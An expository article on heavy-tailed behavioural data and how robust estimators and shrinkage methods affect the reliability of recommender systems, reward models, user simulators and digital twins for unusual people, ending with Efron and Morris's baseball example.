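# Heavy-tailed data and the reliability of learned models of individual people

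## Heavy tails in behavioural data and what it means to model one person

Film services, online shops and AI assistants record what their users choose, write and rate, and machine-learning models use those records to predict what people will want or do next. A small share of users produces much of the data, and a small share of films or products attracts most of the choices. Statisticians describe counts like these with heavy-tailed distributions, in which very large values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. A model that learns from such data can predict well for most people but fail for someone with tastes few others share or unusually strong preferences. Whether to rely on it for such a person depends on the data, the kind of model, and what one means by "rely".

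### The tail index

A distribution is heavy-tailed when its large values become rare more slowly than any exponential rate. *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics* (2025) gives the condition that P(X > x), the probability that a quantity X exceeds x, becomes far larger than e^(-sx) as x grows, for any positive s. Human height is not heavy-tailed, since nobody is ten times as tall as the median adult, but the number of messages people send may well be. By contrast, a million draws from a normal distribution will probably include none more than five standard deviations above the mean, according to *Extreme proxies for causal identification* (2026).

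The best-known heavy tails follow a power law, meaning that P(X > x) is proportional to x^(-a) for large x. The exponent a is called the tail index, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. With a = 1.5, each doubling of x in the tail divides the number of people above x by about 2.8. Under an exponential distribution, this factor grows as x increases.

The index also determines which moments are finite. The moment of order r is the average of X^r, so the mean is the first moment, and the variance depends on the second. For a power-law tail, the moment of order r is infinite whenever r is at least a, a result whose proof is an exercise in the textbook *Economic Networks* (2022). If a is 1 or less, even the mean is infinite. If a is greater than 1 but no more than 2, the mean is finite and the variance is infinite. If a is greater than 2, both are finite, but some higher moments are still infinite.

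Any finite sample from a distribution with infinite variance has a finite variance, but that figure never settles as the sample grows, because eventually a new value outweighs most of the earlier ones. When a sum of heavy-tailed quantities of the usual kinds is very large, the cause is typically one enormous term rather than several fairly large ones.

Some heavy-tailed distributions are not power laws. The lognormal distribution (the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is normal) is heavy-tailed, yet all its moments are finite, as *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) notes. A heavy tail therefore does not imply infinite variance, which has to be established separately in any argument that depends on it.

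Published exponents also need care, because some researchers report the tail index a and others report the exponent of the probability density, which is a + 1. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (Machado, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) gives an exponent of 1.44 for the number of comments each user writes in a Reddit community. The mean is finite if 1.44 is the tail index, but infinite if it is the density exponent, because the tail index is then 0.44.

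### How much the top users hold

The tail index translates directly into a statement about concentration. Suppose the number of records per user has a Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, with smallest value m: P(X > x) = (m/x)^a for every x above m. Suppose also that a is greater than 1, so that the mean exists. The users above some threshold t make up a fraction p = (m/t)^a of all users. Integrating x times the density from t upwards, and dividing by the mean, gives their share of all records, which comes to (m/t)^(a-1). Since m/t equals p^(1/a), the top fraction p of users holds a share of

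p^(1 - 1/a).

With a = 1.5 the exponent is one third, so the top 1% of users hold 0.01^(1/3), or about 21.5%, of the records, and the top 20% hold about 58.5%. With a = 3 the top 1% would hold under 5%. The rule of thumb that 20% of people account for 80% of the total corresponds to a value of a of about 1.16.

Measured data from a hospital system come very close to the worked example. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) reports on a language-model tool that staff use to search and summarise patient records. The 527 most intensive of its 2,635 users, exactly a fifth, carried out 59.0% of all tasks. Intensity here means tasks per active day, so the fifth of users with the most total tasks must account for at least that share.

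Activity is more concentrated on other services. Hollick's *The asymmetry of token consumption* reports that at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, the top 10% of users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) over four weeks. A Pareto distribution with an index of about 1.2 would match that share. Machado and colleagues found that on Reddit in 2021, 20% of commenting users wrote 84% of the comments, while about half wrote only one comment in a month. The 84% share corresponds to an index of roughly 1.1.

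These conversions are only a convenience, because one share fixes a single point and many curves pass through it. On the forum Voat, the top 1% of users wrote a median of 30.4% of the posts that open a discussion, but *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) found that only 9 of 30 time windows supported a pure power law. In *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all the data they tested from X, YouTube and Gab was closer to a power law than to an exponential. They did not test a lognormal, which would also fit such data better than an exponential. There is strong evidence that online behaviour has heavy tails, but much weaker evidence for any exact index.

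Some of the largest values may not come from people. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes WildChat, a public collection of 4.74 million ChatGPT conversations from 2.64 million users, nearly 95% of whom held just one. The mean is 1.8 conversations per user, with a spread of 247.9. If that spread is a standard deviation, at least one account must have held some 34,000 conversations, because the largest count in a set is always at least the sum of the squared counts divided by the sum of the counts. On Reddit, Machado and colleagues identified accounts posting on the order of ten million comments a month, far more than a person could type. Statisticians call data contaminated when some records do not come from the distribution they want to estimate, whether because of error, fraud or automation. An extreme record from a script can look the same in a log as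 one from an unusual person.

### Heavy users, tail items, rare persons and extreme preferences

Discussions of "the tail" run together several things that need not coincide.

A heavy user produces very many records, but who qualifies depends on the unit counted. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied 3.2 million users of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot over one week in June 2026. The median user made 11 requests, and the user at the 90th percentile made 74. Two of the groups it distinguishes, "readers" and "deep-loop users", both made a median of 6 requests, but a typical request consumed 203,000 tokens for a reader and 1.1 million for a deep-loop user. Typical users from the two groups would therefore have equal weight in a model that learns from requests, while in a model that learns from tokens the deep-loop user would have about five times the weight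 of the reader.

Heavy users can also do different things from everyone else. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users tried its coding agent, Codex, in a 28-day period, but Codex produced 16.5% of the output tokens for individual users. The most intensive Codex users ran longer tasks and several agents at once. But heavy use does not imply unusual preferences, since someone can watch forty hours of popular comedies a week.

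A tail item is a film, song or product that few people choose. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) reports that the most popular 5% of adapters, small add-on files that change what an image-generating model draws, accounted for 53.5% of use. Most of the other adapters are tail items. Choosing a tail item does not make a person unusual, since people with ordinary tastes also pick obscure things sometimes.

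A rare person is someone whose tastes or behaviour resemble those of few others in the data. Recommender researchers usually call such a person a "niche user". Someone can be rare solely because of their combination of tastes. A viewer who likes opera, wrestling and cartoons for toddlers may watch only popular titles and still have no close neighbour among a million accounts. A rare person may have few records or many, although in some recommender data many niche users are also heavy users. Rarity also depends on the data set, so the same person may be rare on one service and common on another.

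An extreme preference is one that is far stronger than usual, whoever holds it and whatever it is for. A cook with a severe nut allergy may have otherwise ordinary tastes, but one recipe containing nuts matters more to that cook than a thousand slightly dull ones. Ordinary records are poor measures of how strong a preference is. A five-star scale stops at five, and a click on the better of two options looks the same whether the margin was slight or enormous. So a heavy tail in the number of records per user, which is what nearly all the measurements above concern, is no evidence of a heavy tail in the strength of preferences. Showing a heavy tail in strength requires other data, such as prices paid or sacrifices made.

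### Four kinds of model

A recommender system typically learns a vector, a list of perhaps fifty numbers, for each user and another of the same length for each item. To predict how much a user will like an item, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Park's Stanford lecture *Models of Individuals* summarises collaborative filtering, the idea behind this method, as the assumption that two users who agree on one issue are likely to agree on others. Four ratings are too few to determine fifty numbers, so for a user with a short history, most of the vector reflects other people's ratings or the training method's default settings.

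A reward model predicts which responses people prefer by giving each one a score. Developers then train a chatbot to produce responses with high scores, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) sets out the usual assumptions. Each annotator (a person who compares responses) has a private reward function r and prefers response x to response y with probability 1/(1 + e^(-(r(x) - r(y)))), as in the Bradley-Terry model. Training combines all annotators' comparisons into one reward function, which does not depend on who is asking.

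The formal set-up picks an annotator uniformly at random for each comparison. In real collections, some annotators contribute more than others. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gathered preferences from 3,603 annotators in five countries. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, and the most active completed 249. This tail is short compared with WildChat's, probably because the annotators were paid to do a set task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as an open question how few people could suitably represent a population.

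A user simulator generates user behaviour so that engineers can train or test a system without real users. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, define it as a function that takes the task, the system, information about the user and the interaction history, and returns the user's next action. An engineer can use it to run the same test on two search engines as often as necessary, which is impossible with real people because they learn and tire. Balog and Zhai's *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) adds that simulated users should vary and include occasional outliers, rather than merely replicate average behaviour.

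A digital twin is a language model that receives data about one real person and has to answer as that person. Park presents the idea as a new version of an old method, which builds a central model of the population and then quickly adjusts it to an individual. Here the language model is the central model, and an interview or a list of facts is used to adjust it. Park says this is difficult because data on any one individual are scarce by definition and because individuals are inconsistent, so some of a twin's errors may be on answers the person would not have repeated either.

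### Reliable for whom?

"The model is 80% accurate" can be a claim about a population average, a group or a named person. Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others.

Even the population average is ambiguous, because one can average over records or over people. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, found that about 34% of more than 500,000 English-language WildChat conversations involved generating fiction. Counting one conversation per user lowered the figure to 7.1%, because 2% of the users in the fiction subset had produced over 80% of its conversations. An accuracy score that averages over records would mostly measure how well the model serves those few users. Counting people does not make the sample typical either. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that WildChat users overall behave most like the high-activity users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

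An average over people can still hide poor performance on a small group. Suppose a model scores 0.80 for 99% of users and 0.20 for the remaining 1%. The mean is 0.99 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.794, only 0.006 lower than if the model scored 0.80 for everyone. On a service with a million users, the model fails ten thousand of them. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, a test on 1,000 users has a standard error of about 0.006, so it could not reliably detect a difference that small. A developer who looks only at the mean would also adopt a change that raises the majority's score to 0.81 and lowers the minority's to zero, because the mean would rise to about 0.802.

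Reporting scores by group catches this only if someone knows which group to look for, and rare people by definition do not form large, obvious groups. A simulator that reproduces a group's answers can also predict its members less accurately than one that does not. Suppose 70% of a group answers yes to a question, and the simulator knows nothing else about them. If it answers yes at random for 70% of its simulated people, it reproduces the group exactly but agrees with a given person's real answer only 58% of the time on average (0.7² + 0.3²). If it answers yes for everyone, average agreement rises to 70%, but all disagreement within the simulated group disappears. A claim about a named person therefore needs a test against that person's own answers, ideally with the same questions asked twice to show how far anyone could have predicted them.

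There are four competing proposals for making models reliable for unusual people and extreme preferences: limiting the influence of extreme records, borrowing information from other people, storing rare cases individually, and giving the worst-served people more weight in training. Sceptics hold that for some purposes no model can yet replace asking the real person.

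## The case for limiting the influence of extreme records

The proposal to limit extreme records comes from robust statistics, the study of how far a few bad or unusual records can move an estimate. Its guiding principle is that a few records should not determine the result. In WildChat, for example, one account probably held about 34,000 conversations. If a random sample of 10,000 users included that account, it alone would raise the sample mean from about 1.8 to about 5.2 conversations per user. Most learned models minimise an average loss over their training records, so a few extreme records can shift them too.

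A small artificial population shows what each method does. In it, 99% of people have the value 0 and 1% have the value 100. The value might be the dollars someone would pay to keep a feature, or the loss a model incurs on that person. The true mean is 1, and all of it comes from the 1%. The variance is 99, so the standard deviation σ is about 9.95. This population is not strictly heavy-tailed, because no value exceeds 100, but it isolates what happens to a small group with large values.

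### Contamination, influence and breakdown

Peter Huber proposed the standard model of contaminated data in 1964. Each record comes with probability 1 - ε from the distribution F0 that the analyst wants to learn about, and with probability ε from some other distribution H, about which the analyst knows nothing. The records as a whole therefore follow

F = (1 - ε)F0 + εH.

If H has a different mean from F0, the sample mean converges to the wrong value as the data grow, and the error has no upper limit. Deleting outliers before averaging is not a safe remedy. Loh (2025) notes in *Short course on robust statistics* that outliers can be hard to recognise without a robust estimate to compare them with, and that several together can mask one another.

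Robust statisticians use two main measures of how vulnerable an estimate is. The influence function gives the effect of adding a very small share t of records at a single value x. If T(F) is the estimate for a distribution F, and Δx is the distribution with all its mass at x, the influence of x is the limit, as t goes to zero, of

[T((1 - t)F + tΔx) - T(F)] / t.

The influence of a record x on the mean is x minus the mean, which grows without limit. In the example, a record at 100 has an influence of 99, and a record at one million would have an influence of 999,999. For the median of a smooth distribution, influence depends only on which side of the median x falls, so a record at one million has the same influence as one just above the median. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) notes that an estimator with a bounded influence function also has a bounded approximate bias when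 the data depart slightly from F.

An estimator's breakdown point is the largest share of records that someone could replace with arbitrary values without being able to push the estimate arbitrarily far. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, since changing one record can move it any distance. The median's is just under one half, which is the highest possible for any estimator that shifts by the same amount as the records when they all shift equally. The limit exists because, once half the records are bad, there is no way to tell from the data which half is good.

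A small share of bad records shifts the median very little. Loh works out the worst case when F0 is normal with standard deviation 1. Whatever the bad records contain, a share ε of them can shift the median by at most the standard normal quantile at 1/(2(1 - ε)), and no other estimator of this kind has a smaller worst-case bias. For ε = 1%, the limit is 0.013 standard deviations.

In the example population the median is 0. That is exactly right if the 1% are data-entry errors or scripts, but if they are people, the median does not reflect anyone with a non-zero value.

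### Huber's estimator

The median protects against extreme records, but with clean, normally distributed data it needs about 57% more records than the mean for the same precision. Huber's estimator is a compromise between the two. The sample mean is the number T for which the deviations x - T sum to zero. Huber's estimator is the T for which they sum to zero after each deviation is limited to the range from -k to k. A very large k gives the mean, and a k close to zero gives the median.

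The choice of k depends on how much contamination the analyst expects. Loh derives the value that minimises the worst-case variance for a standard normal F0, which solves

2φ(k)/k - 2Φ(-k) = ε/(1 - ε),

where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative distribution. A common choice, k = 1.345, is the solution for ε of about 5.8%.

In the example, with k = 1.345 in the units of the data, the condition becomes 0.99 × (0 - T) + 0.01 × 1.345 = 0, so T is about 0.014. Setting k for exactly 1% contamination gives a k of about 1.95 and a T of about 0.02. T equals k/99, so it reaches the true mean of 1 only when k is 99, which is too large to limit the influence of any record.

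If the 1% had the value one million instead of 100, the true mean would be 10,000 and Huber's estimate would still be 0.014. The estimate depends on how many people lie far above the rest but not on how far above they lie, so it is a poor measure of extreme preferences, for which that distance matters most.

All of this is consistent with the theory. The result about the best k assumes that F0 and H are both symmetric around the same centre. The mean, the median and Huber's estimator then all estimate the same number, so the best one is the one with the least noise. Counts of records per user are heavily skewed, so the three estimate different numbers.

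### Why the sample mean can fail on genuine data

A newer line of work assumes that every record is genuine. It aims to estimate the mean of the whole population, including the extremes, which is difficult because a sample may contain too many or too few extreme records. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) survey this work in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*. They judge an estimator by the error bound it exceeds with probability at most δ, rather than by its average squared error, because an average can hide occasional very large errors.

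For n independent records with variance σ², the sample mean has variance σ²/n. Chebyshev's inequality then says that, with probability at least 1 - δ, the error is at most

σ/√(nδ).

If the data were normal, the error would be at most about σ√(2 log(2/δ)/n), with natural logarithms here and below. Both bounds shrink at the same rate as n grows, but the bound for normal data grows much more slowly as the required confidence rises. When δ is one in a million, 1/√δ is 1,000, while √(2 log(2/δ)) is about 5.4.

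Chebyshev's inequality gives a loose bound for many distributions, but Catoni (2010) proved in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* that it is close to exact for the worst distribution with a given variance. Finite variance alone therefore cannot justify a much better bound for the sample mean.

For a bad case, suppose that one person in ten million has the value 31,464 and everyone else has 0. The variance is again 99, and the true mean is about 0.003. About one in a thousand samples of 10,000 people includes such a person, and the mean of that sample is about 3.15, roughly a thousand times the true mean. Chebyshev's bound for δ = 0.001 is also 3.15.

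The case for limiting influence is strongest here, because one record determines the estimate and leaving it out causes an error of only 0.003. In the 1% population, by contrast, a sample of 10,000 contains about 100 people from the group, the standard error of the sample mean is 0.1, and the ordinary average works well.

### Median of means

The median-of-means estimator keeps the mean as its target but reduces the effect of rare disasters. An analyst takes these steps:

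1. Choose the acceptable probability of failure, δ.
2. Split the n records at random into k blocks of equal size m, with k equal to 8 log(1/δ), rounded up.
3. Compute the ordinary mean of each block.
4. Report the median of the k block means.

Lugosi and Mendelson give a short proof that this works whenever the variance is finite. Each block mean has variance σ²/m, so by Chebyshev's inequality it lies within 2σ/√m of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median of the block means can be further away than that only if at least half of the blocks are. Each block has at most a one-in-four chance of such a miss, and the blocks are independent, so the chance that half of them miss together is at most e^(-k/8), by Hoeffding's inequality. With k as above this is at most δ. Substituting m = n/k gives an error of at most about

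σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n).

The median therefore has a stronger guarantee than the estimate from any single block. Apart from the constant, the guarantee depends on δ in the same way as it does for normal data. Lugosi and Mendelson call estimators with this property sub-Gaussian.

Because of its constant, the bound is smaller than Chebyshev's only when δ is below about 0.6%, which means confidence levels above 99.4%. Hsu and Sabato (2013), in *Loss Minimization and Parameter Estimation with Heavy Tails*, extend the method to regression and other learning problems. They likewise say that their large constants limit the practical gains to cases that require very high confidence.

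Catoni gives the example of choosing 10 parameters out of 100, which allows about 1.7 × 10^13 combinations. To be 95% sure that the estimated loss is accurate for every combination, an analyst who adds up the failure probabilities must keep each one to about 3 × 10^-15.

For the example population, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, the rule gives 56 blocks of about 179 records. A typical block contains one or two people with the value 100. In about two-thirds of samples, the middle block contains two such people and the estimate is 200/179, or about 1.1. In most of the others, the estimate is about 0.56. The estimate therefore still reflects the people with the value 100, although the plain average is more accurate here.

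### When a small group disappears

Splitting the same data into 2,000 blocks instead of 56 leaves five records in each block. About 95% of the blocks then contain nobody from the 1%, so their means are 0. The median of the means is therefore also 0, and the estimate no longer reflects the group.

The threshold follows from a short calculation. Let a share p of people have a large value and everyone else have 0. A block of m records contains nobody from the group with probability (1 - p)^m. If this exceeds one half, then most blocks are likely to have a mean of 0, and the estimate is 0 too. The condition (1 - p)^m > 1/2 is the same as

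m < log 2 / (-log(1 - p)), or about 0.69/p for small p.

For p = 1%, the limit is 69 records per block, which means dividing a sample of 10,000 into about 145 blocks. Blocks near this size can give either result, because the number of empty blocks varies from sample to sample.

Since m = n/k, the same condition means that a group drops out of the estimate when it supplies fewer than about 0.69k records. With 56 blocks, that is about 39 records, whether the sample has ten thousand or ten million. If an analyst keeps δ fixed and collects more data, any group that makes up a fixed share of the data will therefore eventually enter the estimate.

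An analyst worried about contamination bases the number of blocks on the number of outliers. Laforgue, Staerman and Clémençon (2020), in *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers*, study median of means when some records are outliers of any kind. They require more than twice as many blocks as outliers, so that most blocks always contain no outliers. If outliers make up a fixed share of the data, the number of blocks must grow in proportion to n, so the blocks stay the same size as data are added. Protecting against 100 outliers in 10,000 records takes at least 201 blocks. In the example this guarantees an estimate of 0, because 100 people can occupy at most 100 of the blocks. Laforgue and colleagues warn that with too many blocks the estimator approaches the ordinary median, which is generally a poor estimate of the mean.

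A demand for very high confidence can have the same effect even when contamination is not a concern. In Catoni's example of choosing parameters, the required δ leads to 268 blocks. Suppose the test set has 10,000 people and one candidate model has a loss of 0 on 99% of them and 100 on the rest. Each block has about 37 people, well below the limit of 69, so median of means would estimate the model's average loss as 0 instead of 1. The guarantee still holds, because it allows an error of about 3.3 at that confidence.

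Lugosi and Mendelson show that if finite variance is the only assumption, no single estimator is sub-Gaussian at widely different confidence levels, so the analyst has to choose δ. If the third moment is also finite, one number of blocks, of order √n, can work for a wide range of levels.

### Catoni's estimator and the trimmed mean

Catoni's estimator resembles Huber's, but it compresses large deviations instead of cutting them off at a fixed limit. It replaces each deviation x - T with ψ(α(x - T)), where ψ(u) = log(1 + u + u²/2) for positive u and ψ(-u) = -ψ(u). For small u, ψ(u) is almost equal to u, and for large u it grows only logarithmically. The scale α is proportional to √(log(1/δ)/(nσ²)), so the compression weakens as n grows. According to Lugosi and Mendelson, the error is at most about σ√(2 log(1/δ)/n) with probability 1 - 2δ, and the constant 2 is the best possible. The drawback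 is that α depends on σ², so the analyst must know the variance or an upper bound on it, or use a further procedure that adapts to the data.

In the example, Catoni's estimator gives about 0.98 for a representative sample. Its error is guaranteed to be at most 0.39 at 99.9% confidence, which rules out an estimate of 0 and so protects the group's contribution.

The trimmed mean, the most familiar of these methods, drops a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest records and averages the rest. Lugosi and Mendelson analyse a variant that uses half of the data to set an upper and a lower limit, then averages the other half after moving any value outside the limits to the nearer limit. The fraction of records beyond each limit is proportional to log(1/δ)/n, so it too shrinks as data accumulate. With 10,000 records and δ = 0.001, the fraction is 0.96%, almost exactly the size of the group. The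 upper limit is therefore 100 in slightly more than half of samples, where the estimate is about 1, and 0 in the rest, where the estimate is exactly 0.

The table compares the methods on 10,000 records from the example population, with error bounds that assume nothing beyond a variance of 99.

| Estimator | Typical estimate (true mean 1) | Error bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 1.0 | 3.15 |
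| Median | 0 | none for the mean |
| Huber's estimator, k = 1.345 | 0.014 | none for the mean |
| Median of means, 56 blocks | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Median of means, 2,000 blocks | 0 | 8.9 |
| Catoni's estimator | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Trimmed mean, limits from half the data | about 1, or 0 | 3.8 |

A bound larger than 1 does not rule out an estimate of 0. Three of these methods therefore have valid guarantees for the mean that would still hold if they missed the group entirely, although they usually give sensible estimates.

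### Infinite variance

All of these bounds contain σ, so they say nothing when the variance is infinite, as it is for a power law with a tail index a of 2 or less. *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012) notes that Catoni's estimator has a good guarantee only in terms of the variance. Median of means still works, but more slowly. If the moment of order 1 + α is finite for some α between 0 and 1, Lugosi and Mendelson give an error of order

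(log(1/δ)/n)^(α/(1+α)).

They also give a matching lower bound, so no estimator can guarantee a faster rate when the analyst knows only that this moment is finite.

For a tail index of 1.5, the exponent α/(1+α) is just under one third, so halving the error takes a little over eight times as much data, rather than the four times needed when the variance is finite. It takes more than 64 times as much for an index of 1.2, roughly the value that matched token use at Cursor, and more than 2,000 times as much for 1.1, close to the value for Reddit comments. An analyst who knew that the data followed an exact power law could do much better by estimating the tail index directly, but the evidence for exact power laws in online behaviour is weak. For the most concentrated services, limiting extreme records therefore prevents wild errors, but the mean remains hard to learn.

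### Two different targets

Both lines of work limit large values, but they estimate different things. Catoni warns that his problem "should not be confused with robust statistics". He wants the mean of the distribution that produced the data, whereas robust statistics looks for the centre of an ideal distribution from which the data depart. His limit on large values depends on the sample size, while the limit in robust statistics depends on the amount of contamination. Hsu and Sabato draw the same distinction and want good performance on the distribution that generated the data rather than on a cleaner version of it.

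The error bounds reflect this difference. If a share p of people have a large value and everyone else has 0, the group's contribution to the mean is about σ√p when p is small. Cherapanamjeri and Lee (2024), in *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination*, consider an adversary who inspects the sample and changes any share ε of it. For a single quantity, the best possible error is then of the order of

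σ/√n + σ√ε.

The second term, σ√ε, does not shrink as n grows, and it is the same size as the contribution of a genuine group of share ε. With ε set at 1%, a method can miss an entire group of that size and still meet its guarantee, even with a billion records. For heavy-tailed data without contamination, σ√(log(1/δ)/n) replaces σ√ε, and this term does shrink as n grows. Such a method may miss a fixed number of people, which depends on δ, rather than a fixed share of them.

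Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. To prove that no estimator can do substantially better, Lugosi and Mendelson compare two populations in which nearly everyone has the value 0. In one, a tiny share of people have the value c, and in the other the same share have -c. If that share is of order log(1/δ)/n, a sample of n people has at least about a δ chance of including none of them, in which case the two populations produce identical data. For example, a group that supplies an average of seven records per sample is missing from about one sample in a thousand, and no calculation can recover it from the records that remain.

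The two kinds of method overlap. Cherapanamjeri and Lee prove that any estimator that uses no internal randomness and withstands adversarial contamination also handles heavy tails. The converse is false, since some estimators that are optimal for heavy tails fail against an adversary. The two error bounds coincide when ε equals log(1/δ)/n, which for 10,000 records and δ = 0.001 is 0.07%, or about seven records. Lugosi and Mendelson list resistance to adversarial contamination among the advantages of the trimmed mean, and *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* (2026) cites other algorithms that handle both problems. An analyst therefore cannot tell from a method's name whether it will drop a small group, and has to check whether the share of records the method can disregard stays fixed or shrinks as the data grow.

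A fixed share is appropriate when the extreme records are probably errors, fraud or scripts, or when the aim is to describe a typical person. It is a poor choice when the extreme records may belong to people the model is supposed to serve, although the records alone may not show which case applies. Methods for heavy tails do not build in this loss, but they protect only the group's contribution to an average. In the example, even a perfect estimate of the mean would be wrong for every individual, since nobody has a value near 1. To predict 100 for the right people, a model needs some information about who they are.

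## The case for borrowing information from other people

A model with few records of a person can also learn about that person from everyone else's records. This can help even with rare people, because most of them have unusual combinations of common traits. A viewer who likes opera, wrestling and cartoons for toddlers has a rare mix of tastes, but thousands of other users like opera and thousands like wrestling. If this viewer's opinion of a new opera film depends only on a taste for opera, the ratings of other opera lovers are relevant, even if none of them watches wrestling.

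Statisticians call it "borrowing strength" when they use other people's data to improve an estimate for one person. Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, gives the example of a would-be kidney donor aged 55. A laboratory had measured kidney function in 157 healthy volunteers, but only one was 55, and that person scored -0.01. A line fitted to all 157 gives -1.46 at that age, and Efron writes that most statisticians would prefer this figure. The other 156 volunteers' scores help because kidney function declines with age in a similar way across people.

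### The normal hierarchical model

The simplest version has one trait. Person i has a true value θi, such as how much they like opera, and these values follow a normal distribution across people with mean M and variance A. The model observes xi, which is θi plus normal noise with variance σ². The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is

M + B(xi - M), where B = A/(A + σ²).

B is the share of the variation between observations that comes from real differences between people. Shrinkage moves each observation a fraction 1 - B of the way towards the average. For a person with n observations, we use their mean and replace σ² with σ²/n. If the variance between people, A, equals the variance of a single person's observations, σ², someone with one observation is estimated to be halfway between that observation and the average. The person's own mean gets 80% of the weight with four observations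 and 95% with 19.

Shrinkage reduces the expected squared error, averaged over everyone, from σ² to Bσ², but the benefit is uneven. Let M be 0 and let A and σ² both be 1. For a person with true value θ, the shrunken estimate has an expected squared error of 1/4 + θ²/4, compared with 1 for the raw observation. Shrinkage therefore lowers the expected error for people within about 1.73 of the average and raises it for everyone further out. For someone with a true value of 6, it rises to 9.25. About 8% of a normal population is more than 1.73 from the average, so shrinkage makes the expected error worse for some people even when every assumption of the model is correct.

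### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation, which recommender systems use to learn a vector for each user and each item, applies the same idea to many traits at once. Salakhutdinov and Mnih developed a version in *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization* partly because existing methods performed poorly for users with very few ratings. In the model as described in *Role of Matrix Factorization Model in Collaborative Filtering Algorithm* (2015), the entries of the user and item vectors come from normal distributions with mean zero, and a rating is the dot product of the two vectors plus normal noise.

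Fitting this model means minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on the squared length of every vector. The penalty has the same effect as shrinkage in the one-trait model. If ratings are measured as differences from each film's average, a user with no ratings has a vector of zeros, and the model predicts each film's average rating for that user.

Suppose one entry of the vector measures a taste for opera and another a taste for wrestling, and each film has a 1 in one of these entries and 0 elsewhere. A user rates four opera films and four wrestling films, each two points above average. If the prior variance and the noise variance are equal, both entries are estimated at 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the model predicts that the user will rate an unseen opera film 1.6 points above average. The model estimates the user's tastes from the user's own ratings and uses other people's ratings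 to learn which films are operas, so no other user needs to like both genres. In real systems, the entries seldom have such clear meanings.

This works only for tastes that the shared traits can express. With fifty entries per vector, a viewer's predicted ratings for thousands of films can vary in only fifty independent ways. If a viewer loves films shot in one village and no entry corresponds to that, the model treats the pattern as noise, however many such films the viewer rates. Adding entries helps only if there are enough ratings to estimate them. Because training minimises total error, a trait that matters to a few people is less likely to get an entry than one that matters to many.

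The model also adds up the traits' contributions. Someone who likes opera and cartoons but hates animated operas will get a high predicted rating for an animated opera, unless another entry captures the exception. Models with other structures can relax this additive assumption. *A Recommender System Based on a Double Feature Allocation Model* (2022), for example, describes one that treats each user as a mixture of attitudes, where each rating may reflect a different attitude. Some reward models likewise represent each annotator as a combination of a few shared reward functions.

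### The James-Stein result and its cost

One might object that nobody knows whether people's true values follow a normal distribution. Willard James and Charles Stein proved that shrinkage reduces the expected total error even without that assumption. Suppose there are k people, with k at least 3, and one observation of each, with normal noise of variance 1. Choose any central value m in advance, and let S be the sum of the squared distances of the observations from m. The James-Stein estimate for person i is

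m + (1 - (k - 2)/S)(xi - m).

Whatever the k true values are, the expected total squared error is lower than if each person's own observation were the estimate. This also holds when m is the average of the observations, if k is at least 4 and k - 3 replaces k - 2.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, explain the link with the hierarchical model. If the true values do come from a normal distribution with mean m and variance A, then (k - 2)/S is on average exactly 1/(1 + A), which is the 1 - B of the shrinkage formula. The James-Stein estimator thus learns from the data how much to shrink. They also give a limit on the expected total error,

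k - (k - 2)²/(k - 2 + D),

where D is the sum of the squared distances of the true values from m. If everyone's true value is m, the expected total error is 2, compared with k without shrinkage. If people are very different from one another, D is large and almost nothing is saved.

The guarantee covers only the total expected squared error. Efron and Morris note that one person's expected squared error can be as much as k/4 times what it would be without shrinkage. Suppose 999 of 1,000 people have a true value of 0, one has a true value of 32, and m is 0. Noise in the 999 people's data adds about 1,000 to S, and the outlier adds about another 1,000, so the estimator shrinks everyone by about half. The outlier's estimate is then about 16, with a squared error of around 250 instead of 1. The other 999 people have an expected squared error of about 0.25 each, which adds up to about 250. Shrinkage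 therefore reduces the total from 1,000 to about 500, and the outlier accounts for about half of what remains.

### Roberto Clemente and limited translation

Efron and Morris tested the method on baseball players' batting averages. A batting average is the share of a player's official attempts, or at-bats, that produce a hit. Efron and Morris took 18 major-league players who each had 45 at-bats early in the 1970 season and predicted their averages for the rest of it. They included Roberto Clemente, an exceptionally good hitter, because they expected an extreme player to be a hard case for shrinkage.

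After a transformation that gave every player a noise variance of about 1, the James-Stein formula moved each player's estimate 79% of the way to the group average. The total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the predictions improved for 15 of the 18 players, but not for Clemente. He had hit .400 so far. The formula predicted .290, and he hit .346 over the rest of the season, so shrinkage replaced an overestimate of .054 with an underestimate of .056. Efron later called this "the Clemente problem" and warned that a low total error "can conceal poor performance on genuinely unusual cases".

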